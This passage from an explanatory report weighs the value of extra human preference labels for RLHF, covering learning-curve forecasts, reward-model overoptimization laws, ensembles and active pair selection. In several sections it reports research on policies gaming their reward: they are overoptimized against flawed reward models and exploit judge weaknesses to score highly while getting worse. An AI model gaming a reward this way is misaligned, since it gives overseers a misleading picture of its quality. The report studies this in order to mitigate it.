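One doubling beyond the largest measured size is a defensible limit for a forecast used to decide a purchase. In the invented example, the three fitted curves differ by 0.8 points at 128,000 labels, by 1.5 at 256,000 and by 3.3 at about a million. The developer can also test a forecast over one doubling by fitting the curve without the largest size and comparing its prediction with the measured result. A test over two doublings leaves fewer points to fit and gives less information about the sizes nearest the purchase.

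The image study gives some support for this limit. When Lucas and colleagues fitted curves to half of each dataset and forecast up to the whole, at least one form had a typical error below one point on every task, but the power law's ranged from 0.4 to 6 points. A good forecast one doubling ahead is therefore possible, but the developer still has to find out which form works.

The limit should be tighter in some cases. If no functional form predicts the result at the largest measured size with an error smaller than the gain that would justify buying more labels, the developer should assume that the next doubling will bring no more gain than the last measured one. The same applies if the curve rises anywhere by more than its noise. If the new labels will come from different prompts or labelers, the old curve is a poor guide to their value, even for a short extrapolation, and a small trial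 batch is a better one.

Longer forecasts can still help with rough comparisons. If the error stays above a required level at a million labels even under the most optimistic functional form, the developer can stop considering labels as the way to reach that level.

The hypothetical developer can plan on the next 64,000 labels raising the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 0.8 percentage points, with a range of 0.4 to 1.4. The 0.8 estimate comes from the functional form that best predicted accuracy at the dataset sizes withheld from fitting. The policy may improve by more or less than the gain in reward-model accuracy suggests.

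## How the trained model improves with more labels

The hypothetical developer expects another 64,000 labels to make the reward model about 0.8 points more accurate. Customers use only the policy, so the developer still has to estimate how much the more accurate reward model would improve it. The improvement depends on how far the developer lets the policy move from its starting point, and it is usually small for a single doubling of the labels.

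### Why the gains are not proportionate

A response can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training encourages both kinds equally. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a simple case in which the score equals true quality plus an independent error. If both follow normal distributions, a response that scores one point above the average is better than the average by only

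variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

points. If the two variances are equal, half of any rise in the score is real. More labels shrink the error and raise that share, but the policy was already getting much of the benefit from the weaker reward model.

For best-of-N, the same assumptions give a rough conversion from accuracy to quality. Selection achieves ρ times the gain of a perfect reward model, where ρ is the correlation between the score and true quality. The reward model ranks a random pair of responses correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Suppose the developer's labelers agree on 74% of pairs and every pair is equally contentious. Under the forecast, ρ then rises from about 0.78 to 0.80, and the gain from best-of-N grows by about 3%, for example from 10 points to 10.3 on some quality scale. The forecast's range of 0.4 to 1.4 points of accuracy corresponds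 to a roughly 1.5% to 5% larger gain.

That calculation assumes that the errors stay the same size as the policy changes. In practice they tend to grow, because the policy starts producing responses unlike the labeled ones. Gao and colleagues expect such errors, including the bias toward longer answers described earlier, to be the main cause of overoptimization.

### Gao's experiments with a simulated judge

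Measuring overoptimization takes far more human judgments than most teams can afford, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human labelers with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team set aside a tenth of them for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

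Two formulas described the gain in gold score. In both, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The team chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Under that formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls.

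The formulas explain why the value of extra labels depends on the divergence budget. As an invented example, suppose α is 1 and more labels lower β from 0.25 to 0.225. The divergence for best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives the following gains.

| Responses sampled (N) | KL divergence | Gain with fewer labels | Gain with more labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
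| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.81 | 1.02 | 0.21 |
| The best N for each | 4.0 and 4.9 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.11 |

The same labels appear to be worth seven times as much at N = 10,000 as at N = 8. A developer who samples only eight responses gains little from the better reward model. At N = 10,000, much of the apparent benefit comes from reducing damage that the developer could have avoided without more labels by sampling fewer responses. Only the last row compares the best policy available before buying the labels with the best one available after.

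Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labels, mostly with a 12-million-parameter reward model. More labels gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and optimizing against them barely raised the gold score. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more labels, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

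To check whether the small datasets had simply allowed too few training steps, the team made four passes over 2,000 comparisons instead of one. The gold score did not change, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons scored substantially higher. The improvement came from the information in the new labels rather than from extra training.

The threshold is probably out of date, because the 8-billion-parameter reward models that Kaufmann and colleagues trained reached 71% accuracy with about 580 comparisons. Gao and colleagues also had doubts about their finding that larger reward models need as many labels as small ones to pass the threshold, because other results inside OpenAI contradicted it.

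The paper gives no formula relating the two constants to the number of labels. Both changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but their relation to dataset size was, in the paper's words, "not as cleanly described". The team suspected that two reward models with the same log loss on test comparisons would stand up to optimization equally well, whether the loss came from a larger model or from more labels, and they found weak evidence for this. If this holds, a developer can forecast more about the policy from the log-loss curve than from the accuracy curve.

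### Noisy labels, ensembles and DPO

Gao's gold model labeled consistently, unlike a group of human labelers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and flipped 25% of the labels. They also optimized the policy against five reward models at once, all trained on the same data but with different random seeds. The policy's reward was either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement.

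Both methods improved results at every number of labels tested, beyond the improvement from the labels themselves. With best-of-N and noisy labels, a group of five 44-million-parameter reward models improved final quality by up to about 75% over a single one. With PPO, a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimization when the policy trained against such a group, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality.

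Those percentages are much larger than any improvement that doubling the labels seems likely to bring, but they describe policies after a fixed amount of optimization. Some of the improvement came from recovering performance that policies had lost by being optimized past their peak, as in the N = 10,000 row above. The paper's comparison of dataset sizes also fixes the amount of optimization, so it probably overstates the value of labels to a developer who stops optimizing at the peak.

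Policies trained with DPO also overoptimize, even though DPO has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge policies trained with DPO and similar methods. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the relation between KL divergence and win rate with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

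### A formula for the number of labels

Aouad and colleagues, at MIT, derived the relation that Gao's team could not find. In their formula, the largest gain that a policy can achieve is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget. Whichever of the two is smaller limits the policy. With few labels, a larger budget is useless, and with a small budget, more labels are.

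The proof uses a simplified model. Every possible response has a true quality, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random share *p* of all responses is relevant. The starting policy has no information about quality, so it picks an average response. The proof then places two limits on any better policy.

The first limit comes from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of the relevant labeled responses. The best of *m* draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. Allowing for prompts with no relevant labeled response, the gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

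The other limit comes from the budget. For any positive number *t*, a standard inequality from information theory shows that a policy at divergence K can gain at most

K/t + tσ²/2

This expression reaches its minimum, σ√(2K), at t = √(2K)/σ. The same square root appears in best-of-N, where the divergence grows with the logarithm of N and the best response improves with the square root of that logarithm.

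Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get close to these limits. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and reveals the full ranking of those responses. The policy then draws a random group of relevant responses, no larger than the budget allows, and chooses the best. For large M and K, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. The same formula holds with noisy labels, but achieving it takes more of them.

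In practice, K should increase by the same amount as the logarithm of pM. A slower increase loses some of the labels' potential benefit, and a faster one risks overoptimization. Doubling the labels adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the logarithm. For best-of-N, raising K by that amount means doubling N, the number of samples.

The advice is harder to apply to PPO. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, partly because each update starts where the last one ended. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is only 11.5, while some of the PPO runs described earlier reached divergences approaching 100. A PPO developer can infer from the formula that the best budget should rise slowly with the number of labels, but has to find its size by experiment.

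### How well the formula fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the gold score at the best value of N. This is the right comparison for valuing labels because it gives each reward model its own divergence budget.

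For the smallest reward model with clean labels, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. This is strong evidence that returns diminish at least as fast as a logarithm. The results were similar when the team reweighted the same responses to imitate ideal reinforcement learning instead of using best-of-N.

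√(ln M) was much harder to distinguish from ln M. For the smallest reward model, ln M explained 99.0%, and chance could easily produce the difference from √(ln M). With noisy labels, of which 33.6% were flipped, ln M fitted the smallest model's results slightly better, and the tests showed no clear advantage for either form. √(ln M) fitted clearly better only for the two larger reward models with clean labels.

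The experiment has larger limitations than this:

- The judge was another reward model, so the results leave out anything that makes human preferences harder to learn.
- Nobody trained a policy. Both methods chose among responses that the starting policy had already written, and Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training to future work.
- With 300 comparisons per prompt, even the largest dataset covered only 1,000 prompts. A labeling contract would normally spread 300,000 comparisons over many more.
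- Each training update used 600 comparisons in a single pass, which means one update for the smallest dataset and 500 for the largest. Part of the early rise could come from the extra updates. Gao's four-pass check addressed this for much older models, but there was no such check here.

The theory also slightly overestimated the gain from searching for an exceptional response, because it assumed that gold scores were normally distributed. For the four prompts that the team examined closely, the scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones, so there were fewer exceptional responses to find.

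### What a doubling is worth

If the gain is exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 100,000 to 200,000 labels multiplies it by

√(12.21 / 11.51) ≈ 1.03

That is a 3% increase for twice the labels. The hypothetical developer's move from 64,000 to 128,000 labels also gives 3%, matching the earlier conversion from accuracy. The agreement is reassuring, but it does not independently confirm the result, because both calculations assume normally distributed quality and neither includes policy training.

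The 3% also assumes that the curve has no intercept, whereas Aouad and colleagues fitted one. If the policy gained nothing from the first 600 labels and the curve rose from there, doubling from 100,000 would add about 12%. Similarly, if the share *p* of responses relevant to a given prompt is only one in a thousand, the theoretical limit rises by 6%, because the labels generalize poorly and the policy has gained less so far.

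By comparison, the choice between √(ln M) and ln M hardly matters when deciding whether to buy more labels. If both curves start from zero at 600 labels and meet at 300,000, doubling the labels to 600,000 would increase the total gain by 9% under √(ln M) and 11% under ln M.

Even the higher of these figures would raise the win rate only modestly. Suppose people prefer the current policy to its starting point 70% of the time, and gains in quality translate directly into differences in Bradley–Terry scores. A 3% larger gain would raise the win rate to 70.5%, and a 12% larger gain would raise it to 72%. Compared directly with the current policy, the new one would win 50.6% or 52.5% of the time, respectively.

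### Where policy training levels off

Policy training can fall short of even these forecasts. Hou and colleagues got much smaller gains from PPO than from best-of-N sampling. They also tracked their policies during training on more than 200,000 prompts. Scores on math and coding benchmarks rose quickly and then leveled off, while the reward model's score kept climbing. They suspect the cause is errors in the reward model, the optimization method, or both.

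More labels might help if the reward model is the cause of the problem, but the experiment doesn't settle that. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on different amounts of data, using 11,000 math questions with up to 40 solutions each. Adding either questions or solutions improved best-of-N results, and for the same amount of data, adding questions helped more. However, the labels recorded whether a solution was correct, not which one a person preferred, and the team did not train policies with these reward models.

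Hou and colleagues found that replacing a 9-billion-parameter reward model with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the PPO policy's average over five benchmarks from 52.3 to 53.5 when the policy sampled four responses per prompt during training. With 16 responses per prompt, the average rose only from 53.0 to 53.6. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. They suggest that the larger one had overfitted to noise in the preference labels. If so, cleaner labels would have helped chat more than a larger reward model did.

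Larger policies gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern in smaller models, where a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A developer could therefore use a small policy to look for the right divergence budget, but it would probably overstate how much the labels would improve a larger one.

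### More prompts are not more labels

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance report that adding five million newly collected prompts to their original one million for PPO training brought no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined. This result is not evidence against buying labels, because the team added prompts rather than preference labels.

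The policy was trained on these prompts with feedback only from automatic judges. No person had compared responses to these prompts. Adding more such prompts gives the policy more chances to raise its score but does not make the score more accurate.

The problem may have been that the judge overrated many responses to the new prompts. It compared each response with a reference answer and gave a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant equally good. About 90% of the new prompts produced scores above 0.5, but when the team read the responses, they found that many were worse than the reference and had scored well by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

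They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, where the policy could still improve and the judge was harder to exploit. This selection, combined with a schedule that put math and coding first, raised their smaller model's overall test score from 37.7 to 38.8. Raising the share of new prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the policy worse again. Each increase added prompts with higher scores, so the quality of the added prompts probably explains the decline more than their number does.

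The accuracy of the feedback affected how long training remained useful. On tasks that a program could check, scores improved throughout. With a judge that was given the correct answer, they improved for about 2,800 steps. With a judge that wasn't, they improved for about 2,100 steps and then fell. If human labels made the judge more accurate on tasks without correct answers, training might remain useful for longer on those tasks, so the study gives weak support for the value of more labels.

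DPO is different because it needs labeled responses for every training prompt, so adding prompts means adding labels. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe for post-training, found that policies trained with DPO improved as the preference data covered more prompts. Pairing the same prompts with new responses helped little. Language models supplied the preferences, so the result may not fully apply to human labels.

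### Comparing policies at different label counts

No published study has measured how a modern policy improves with the number of human labels while tuning the divergence budget for each label count. A developer can measure this on a small scale with labels it already has.

Experiments that measure this improvement should compare policies trained on widely different numbers of labels. If doubling the labels gives the new policy a win rate of 50.6% against the old one, detecting the difference takes roughly 50,000 judgments. If one policy is trained on 4,000 labels and another on 64,000, the second should win about 52.8% of the time by the zero-intercept formula. Detecting that difference takes about 2,400 judgments, before allowing for variation between training runs.

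1. Take the reward models trained on 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 labels for the learning curve.
2. Train a policy against each one, from the same starting point and on the same prompts. Use a small KL penalty and save the policy at regular intervals, so that each run provides a range of divergences.
3. Score the saved policies on a set of validation prompts, using a judge that did not learn from these labels. Pick the best policy from each run. If it is the last one saved, train for longer.
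4. Have people compare the three chosen policies on new prompts, with separate prompts for each serious kind of failure.
5. Repeat the smallest and largest label counts with a different seed.

Saving checkpoints during one training run takes less compute than repeating the run with several penalty sizes. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the other training settings. A second run with a larger penalty would test whether the result holds under the settings being used.

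With DPO, the developer has to vary β and the learning rate instead, because results from a single setting can mislead. In *Tulu 3*, with a 70-billion-parameter policy, one preference dataset beat another by 1.6 points at the higher of two learning rates but lost by 3.2 points at the lower one. DPO runs do take less compute than PPO runs. In the same project, a DPO run took about four hours on one machine, and a PPO run took about 28 hours on two.

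If the best policies keep improving from 16,000 to 64,000 labels, the next doubling should bring half of that improvement if the gain follows ln M, and slightly less than half if it follows √(ln M). If the reward model improves over that range but the best policies don't, more labels of the same kind are a poor purchase until the developer finds out what is limiting the policies. Labels on the trained policy's own responses may be a better purchase.

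## Which labels to collect next

The forecasts so far assume that the next 64,000 labels will resemble the 64,000 already collected. But a developer can choose which responses people compare, how many people judge each pair and how carefully they judge. These choices can affect the value of a batch more than its size does, although the largest published gains come from experiments with simulated labelers.

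### New pairs or repeated judgments

Suppose each labeler picks the better response 70% of the time, independently of the others. If three labelers judge the same pair, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time, at three times the price of a single judgment.

For training, the same money is usually better spent on labeling new pairs than on relabeling old ones. As with the flipped labels earlier, the number of labels needed to average out the noise is proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the probability that a label is right. Since 2p − 1 is 0.568 for a majority label and 0.4 for a single label, one majority label is worth (0.568 / 0.4)², or about two single labels, but it costs as much as three.

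That comparison assumes that the pairs are free. If producing a pair costs as much as judging it, one pair with three judgments costs the same as two pairs with one judgment each, and the two options are about equally good. Repeated judgments are the better choice when a pair costs more to produce than to judge, for example when a doctor has to write each prompt. They also make sense when the developer has run out of suitable new pairs, as can happen with rare safety failures. In either case, training on all three votes is better than training on the majority alone, because a 3–0 vote is stronger evidence than a 2–1 vote.

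Majority voting makes shared mistakes more likely. If a polished but wrong answer fools most people and each labeler is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time. Majority voting also hides real differences in taste, which take many judgments to measure accurately. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that estimating to within ten points the share of people who prefer one response takes 28 to 97 judgments per pair, if the true share is between 30% and 70%.

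New pairs are also a better use of the budget than repeat labels when building a test set. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that the best way to find the more accurate of two classifiers on a fixed budget is to collect one label each on more examples, which agrees with the earlier calculation for test comparisons. MultiPref already has four judgments per pair, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues trained on one of the four, picked at random, and tested against the majority, which is a sensible way to use repeat labels that already exist.

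A developer can use its own data to compare new pairs with repeated judgments, keeping the total number of judgments fixed. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) compared 12,000 examples labeled once with 4,000 labeled three times.

### Careful labels or cheap ones

The same formula can be used to compare labels of different quality. If careful labelers are right 80% of the time and hurried ones 70%, a careful label is worth (0.6 / 0.4)² = 2.25 hurried ones. This holds only if the errors are random. If the hurried labelers share a preference for longer answers, collecting more of their labels won't average it out.

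Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between cheap labels and correct ones, which cost ten times as much. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on two-way classification questions, first with cheap labels from a much smaller model and then with correct labels. The table gives the best mix at each budget for this basic method, averaged over three tasks. Adding two labeled examples to each prompt raised accuracy by up to five points.

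| Budget, in correct labels | Accuracy | Best share of cheap labels |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | All |
| 65 | 70% | All |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | None |

When the budget is very small, it can't cover enough correct labels to train the model, so it is better to buy cheap ones. Cheap labels add nothing at the largest budgets, which cover plenty of correct labels. For budgets in between, a mixture works best. At a budget of 257, 90% of the labels in the mixture are cheap, but they account for only about half of the spending.

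Larger models needed fewer correct labels. Between 256 and 1,024 correct labels brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew, but did not reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew. The budget at which cheap labels stop being worthwhile probably falls as models grow.

These thresholds don't apply to preference labels, because the questions had correct answers, the prices were invented, and a small model makes different mistakes from a hurried person. But the general pattern seems likely to hold, and a developer who already has 64,000 labels is probably past the stage where cheap labels help most.

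*Skywork-Reward-V2* later combined human and automatic curation as well. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 preference pairs, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. The automatic stage produced the largest gains, whereas adding uncurated pairs had produced almost none. Pairs that people have not verified can therefore be useful at a very large scale, provided they are filtered.

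### Labels on the current policy's responses

Labels also lose value as the policy changes. Suppose training has taught the policy to write two-sentence lease summaries. Another label showing that people prefer two sentences to nine would add little, because the policy no longer writes nine-sentence summaries. It would be more useful to compare two short summaries, one of which leaves out the tenant's right to end the lease early.

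On-policy refresh means repeatedly collecting comparisons on the latest policy's responses and retraining on them. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early example, in which the company updated its reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human labels. Meta followed a similar pattern with weekly batches for *Llama 2*.

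*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) cites the Anthropic paper as evidence that such updates improve performance. It adds that more frequent updates improve performance further but require more computation, because each round trains new models from the start.

### Choosing pairs by disagreement

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then tested how much further refresh could go. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. The labeler was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It converted its scores for two responses into a Bradley–Terry probability and then drew its choice at random, so the labels were noisy. The team compared four algorithms:

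- Offline RLHF collects every label on the starting policy's responses, then trains a reward model and optimizes the policy.
- Periodic RLHF repeats that process after every 25,600 labels. The new responses come from the latest policy, and both models train again from their starting points on all the labels so far.
- Online RLHF makes a small update to both models after every 64 labels. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the labeler compares two of them picked at random.
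- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF, except that the labeler compares the two responses whose outcome is most uncertain.

Periodic RLHF takes about eight rounds to use 200,000 labels. Each round trains the reward model on all the labels collected so far, so training processes about 4.5 times as many labels as a single run would. Online RLHF avoids this repetition, but earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed.

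The team prevented the collapse with an "affirmative nudge". Each update normally makes a response more likely if the reward model gives it a better than even chance of winning its comparison, and less likely otherwise. The nudge adds a small positive constant to that signal, which slightly favors making the sampled responses more likely.

To measure uncertainty, the team attached 100 small networks, called heads, to the reward model. Each head starts from different random values but learns from the same labels, so the heads tend to agree where the labels provide enough evidence and disagree elsewhere. The 16 responses to a prompt form 120 pairs. For each pair, each head estimates the probability that one response will beat the other, and the algorithm selects the pair whose estimates have the highest variance.

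Suppose half of the 100 heads give a probability of 0.9 and half give 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, so a label would show which half is closer to the truth. If all the heads give 0.5, the average is the same but the variance is zero. Every head already predicts a toss-up, so another label would add little information.

One of the team's prompts asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The heads disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral". A label on the first pair would provide almost no information about what makes an answer good.

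Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The win rate was the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulated labeler would prefer the trained policy to the starting one. According to the paper, earlier work on active selection had reported reducing the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on a much narrower range of prompts.

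The tenfold saving came from the whole system, including the frequent updates and the nudge. Even without selecting pairs by disagreement, periodic and online RLHF did much better than offline RLHF, so a developer who adopts only the selection rule should expect a smaller saving. Independent teams will find the result hard to check because the paper deliberately leaves out details needed to reproduce it.

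Human labelers would also make the schedule hard to keep. Using 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 310 updates, and each update has to wait for its batch to be labeled. A developer whose vendor delivers labels once a week would be running something closer to periodic RLHF.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion. They fitted the same formula to the win rates of both algorithms:

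w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

w(n) is the win rate after n labels, and a is the number of labels at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. The constant b sets how quickly losses shrink, with each doubling of the labels multiplying the share of comparisons the policy loses by 2^(−b). The fitted curve is a power law without a floor, the form that underestimated future error in the invented example.

The paper does not report a or b, but the two savings imply the ratio between the exponents. Between the tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and the thousandfold saving at a million, the exploration algorithm's labels increase 50 times, and the offline labels needed to match it increase 5,000 times. The exponent b must therefore be ln 5,000 / ln 50, or about 2.2, times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF. If it were 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold, and if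 it were 2.5 times as large, about 3,500-fold. Small errors in the fitted exponents could therefore change the projection substantially.

The offline curve also has to extend from 200,000 labels to a billion, which is more than 12 doublings, whereas one doubling was a defensible limit for deciding on a purchase.

Another problem is that the formula's predicted win rate rises toward 100%. Suppose offline RLHF wins 70% of comparisons with 200,000 labels and b is 0.1. The formula predicts 72% with 400,000 labels and 87% with a billion. But the starting policy probably answers some prompts as well as any policy could. If the labeler were indifferent on 30% of the prompts, the win rate could never exceed 85%, so neither algorithm would reach 87% with any number of labels. Near such a ceiling, a tiny difference in quality can correspond to a huge difference in label counts, as it did in the image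 study.

The simulated labeler probably makes both savings look better than they would be with people. It chooses by the same Bradley–Terry formula that the reward models assume, and it also judges the final win rates, so any quirk of the labeler that the policy learned to exploit would count as an improvement. The pairs the heads disagree on may also be the ones people find hardest to judge. The tenfold saving is good evidence that refresh and selection can help a lot with a consistent labeler, but labeling budgets should not rely on the thousandfold figure.

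### Near-ties or large differences

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for labeling pairs that are close to a tie. Their rule puts a confidence interval around each pair's estimated score difference. If the interval excludes zero, the reward model already knows which response is better. The rule picks the pair with the largest value of

half the interval's width − |estimated difference|

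Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 2.0 ± 1.5 and another has 0.2 ± 0.6. Their values are −0.5 and 0.4, so the rule selects the second pair. Choosing the pair with the widest interval would select the first, although it is already clear which response in that pair is preferred.

The advantage can be large in theory. Suppose that 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a true score difference of 1 and the last has a difference of 0.1. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Zhao and Jun's rule needs about 200 labels (100 + 1/0.1²) to rank all the pairs correctly, while a method based on the widest interval needs about 10,000 (100/0.1²).

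They also tested the rule on Anthropic's preference data, training only a final scoring layer on top of a fixed 2-billion-parameter model. The rule gave consistently higher accuracy than random selection and four other methods. It also did better on average in best-of-8, though some confidence intervals included zero.

The theory treats every ranking error as equally bad, which seems wrong for near-ties. If the last pair's difference were 0.01, ranking that pair alone would take about 10,000 labels, even though choosing the wrong response would hardly matter.

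Lin and colleagues found that pairs with large differences in reward score work better. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's data, used it to score the same pairs, and kept those with the largest differences. They then trained new reward models on the pairs they kept and used PPO to train policies. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table shows each method's best win rate, with the share of labels used.

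| Policy | All labels | Random subset | Largest differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70% of labels) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

The filtered reward models were about as accurate as the others on test comparisons, but their scores were more spread out. Razin and colleagues argue that a wider spread of scores lets PPO improve the policy faster, which may explain part of the gain.

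However, this method did not reduce the number of labels that had to be collected, because the team used all of them to calculate the score differences before discarding about half. The result is useful for choosing which existing labels to train on, but it does not show which new ones to collect.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) selected response pairs before labeling them. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, a selection rule picked two, and an AI judge labeled them. The team then trained DPO policies and reward models on the labeled pairs. The table shows the gains over the starting model, in points.

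| Selection rule | DPO policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Large predicted difference, with some randomness | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest difference that is still plausible | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Responses from a 32-billion- and a 0.6-billion-parameter model, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

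DPO produced better policies with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for large differences than with 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset. In the DPO results, more than half of the third rule's lead over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, one of the four benchmarks.

The last row helps explain how both findings can be right. Those pairs produced the best DPO policies without any judgments, since the team assumed that the larger model's response was better. DPO can learn a great deal from a clear example of what to write and what to avoid, but the developer doesn't need to pay a person to identify which is which. A pair can therefore be valuable for training even when a human label on it adds almost nothing. Human labels add the most when it is hard to predict which response a person will prefer.

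Not every near-tie is informative, though. Suppose two responses differ only in how concise they are, and the developer wants to know how much people value concision. If p is the probability that the more concise response wins, the information in a label is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (difference in concision)²

The first part is highest at a tie, but a tie here means the responses are almost equally concise, so the second part is close to zero. The product of the two parts is highest when about 92% of people would choose the same response.

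Two responses can be nearly tied because their different strengths offset each other. One might be accurate but curt, and the other friendly but vague. A label on that pair shows which quality matters more, so it is much more informative than a label on two nearly identical answers. Selecting pairs on which the reward model's heads disagree favors such pairs over those the heads agree are close to even.

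Noise still limits how much a reward model can learn from near-ties. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* calculates that, in one simple case, labelers would be right on only 67.5% of random pairs. Their accuracy would rise with the difference in quality, so labels on near-ties are closer to coin flips. Zhao and Jun's small scoring layer could average out much of that noise, while a fully trained reward model might memorize some of it.

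### When random selection is enough

Selecting for large differences may also need a varied pool of responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection in online DPO, where the current policy writes all the responses. The selection rule picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in the policy's implied scores. Win rates were no better than with random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

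They tested only one rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Responses from a single policy probably differ less than responses from 30 models, which leaves less to gain from choosing among them. Asghari and colleagues benefited from selecting among a single policy's responses, but they used a separate reward model with 100 heads and found that their online method was not competitive without a separate reward model.

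Selecting pairs did prevent some failures in Oh and colleagues' experiments. With random pairs and a safety judge, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, its average hardly changed. The benefit was much smaller for the other models. With a weak judge, some policies had win rates above 90% even though their benchmark accuracy fell by more than ten points, so win rates alone would not have revealed the decline.

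### Piloting a selection rule

A learning curve from randomly sampled labels does not predict how much selected labels would help. The hypothetical developer expects another 64,000 random labels to add 0.8 points. If the developer assumed, based on the DeepMind result, that 64,000 selected labels were as useful as 640,000 random ones, the forecast would rise to about 2.2 points. But DeepMind found that tenfold saving with a different model and a simulated labeler, and measured policy quality rather than reward-model accuracy.

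If a rule picks the most useful pairs first, later batches from the same pool will be less useful, so the early part of the curve for selected labels can also be misleading. The best rule may also change with the budget. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that a method borrowed from voting theory consistently beat random pair sampling when the annotation budget was virtually unlimited, but this result offers little help in choosing a rule for a small batch.

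A developer can run the first trial on labels already held, then pay for a small live one:

1. Train a reward model on 16,000 random labels. Use the selection rule to pick 16,000 of the other 48,000 pairs without looking at their labels.
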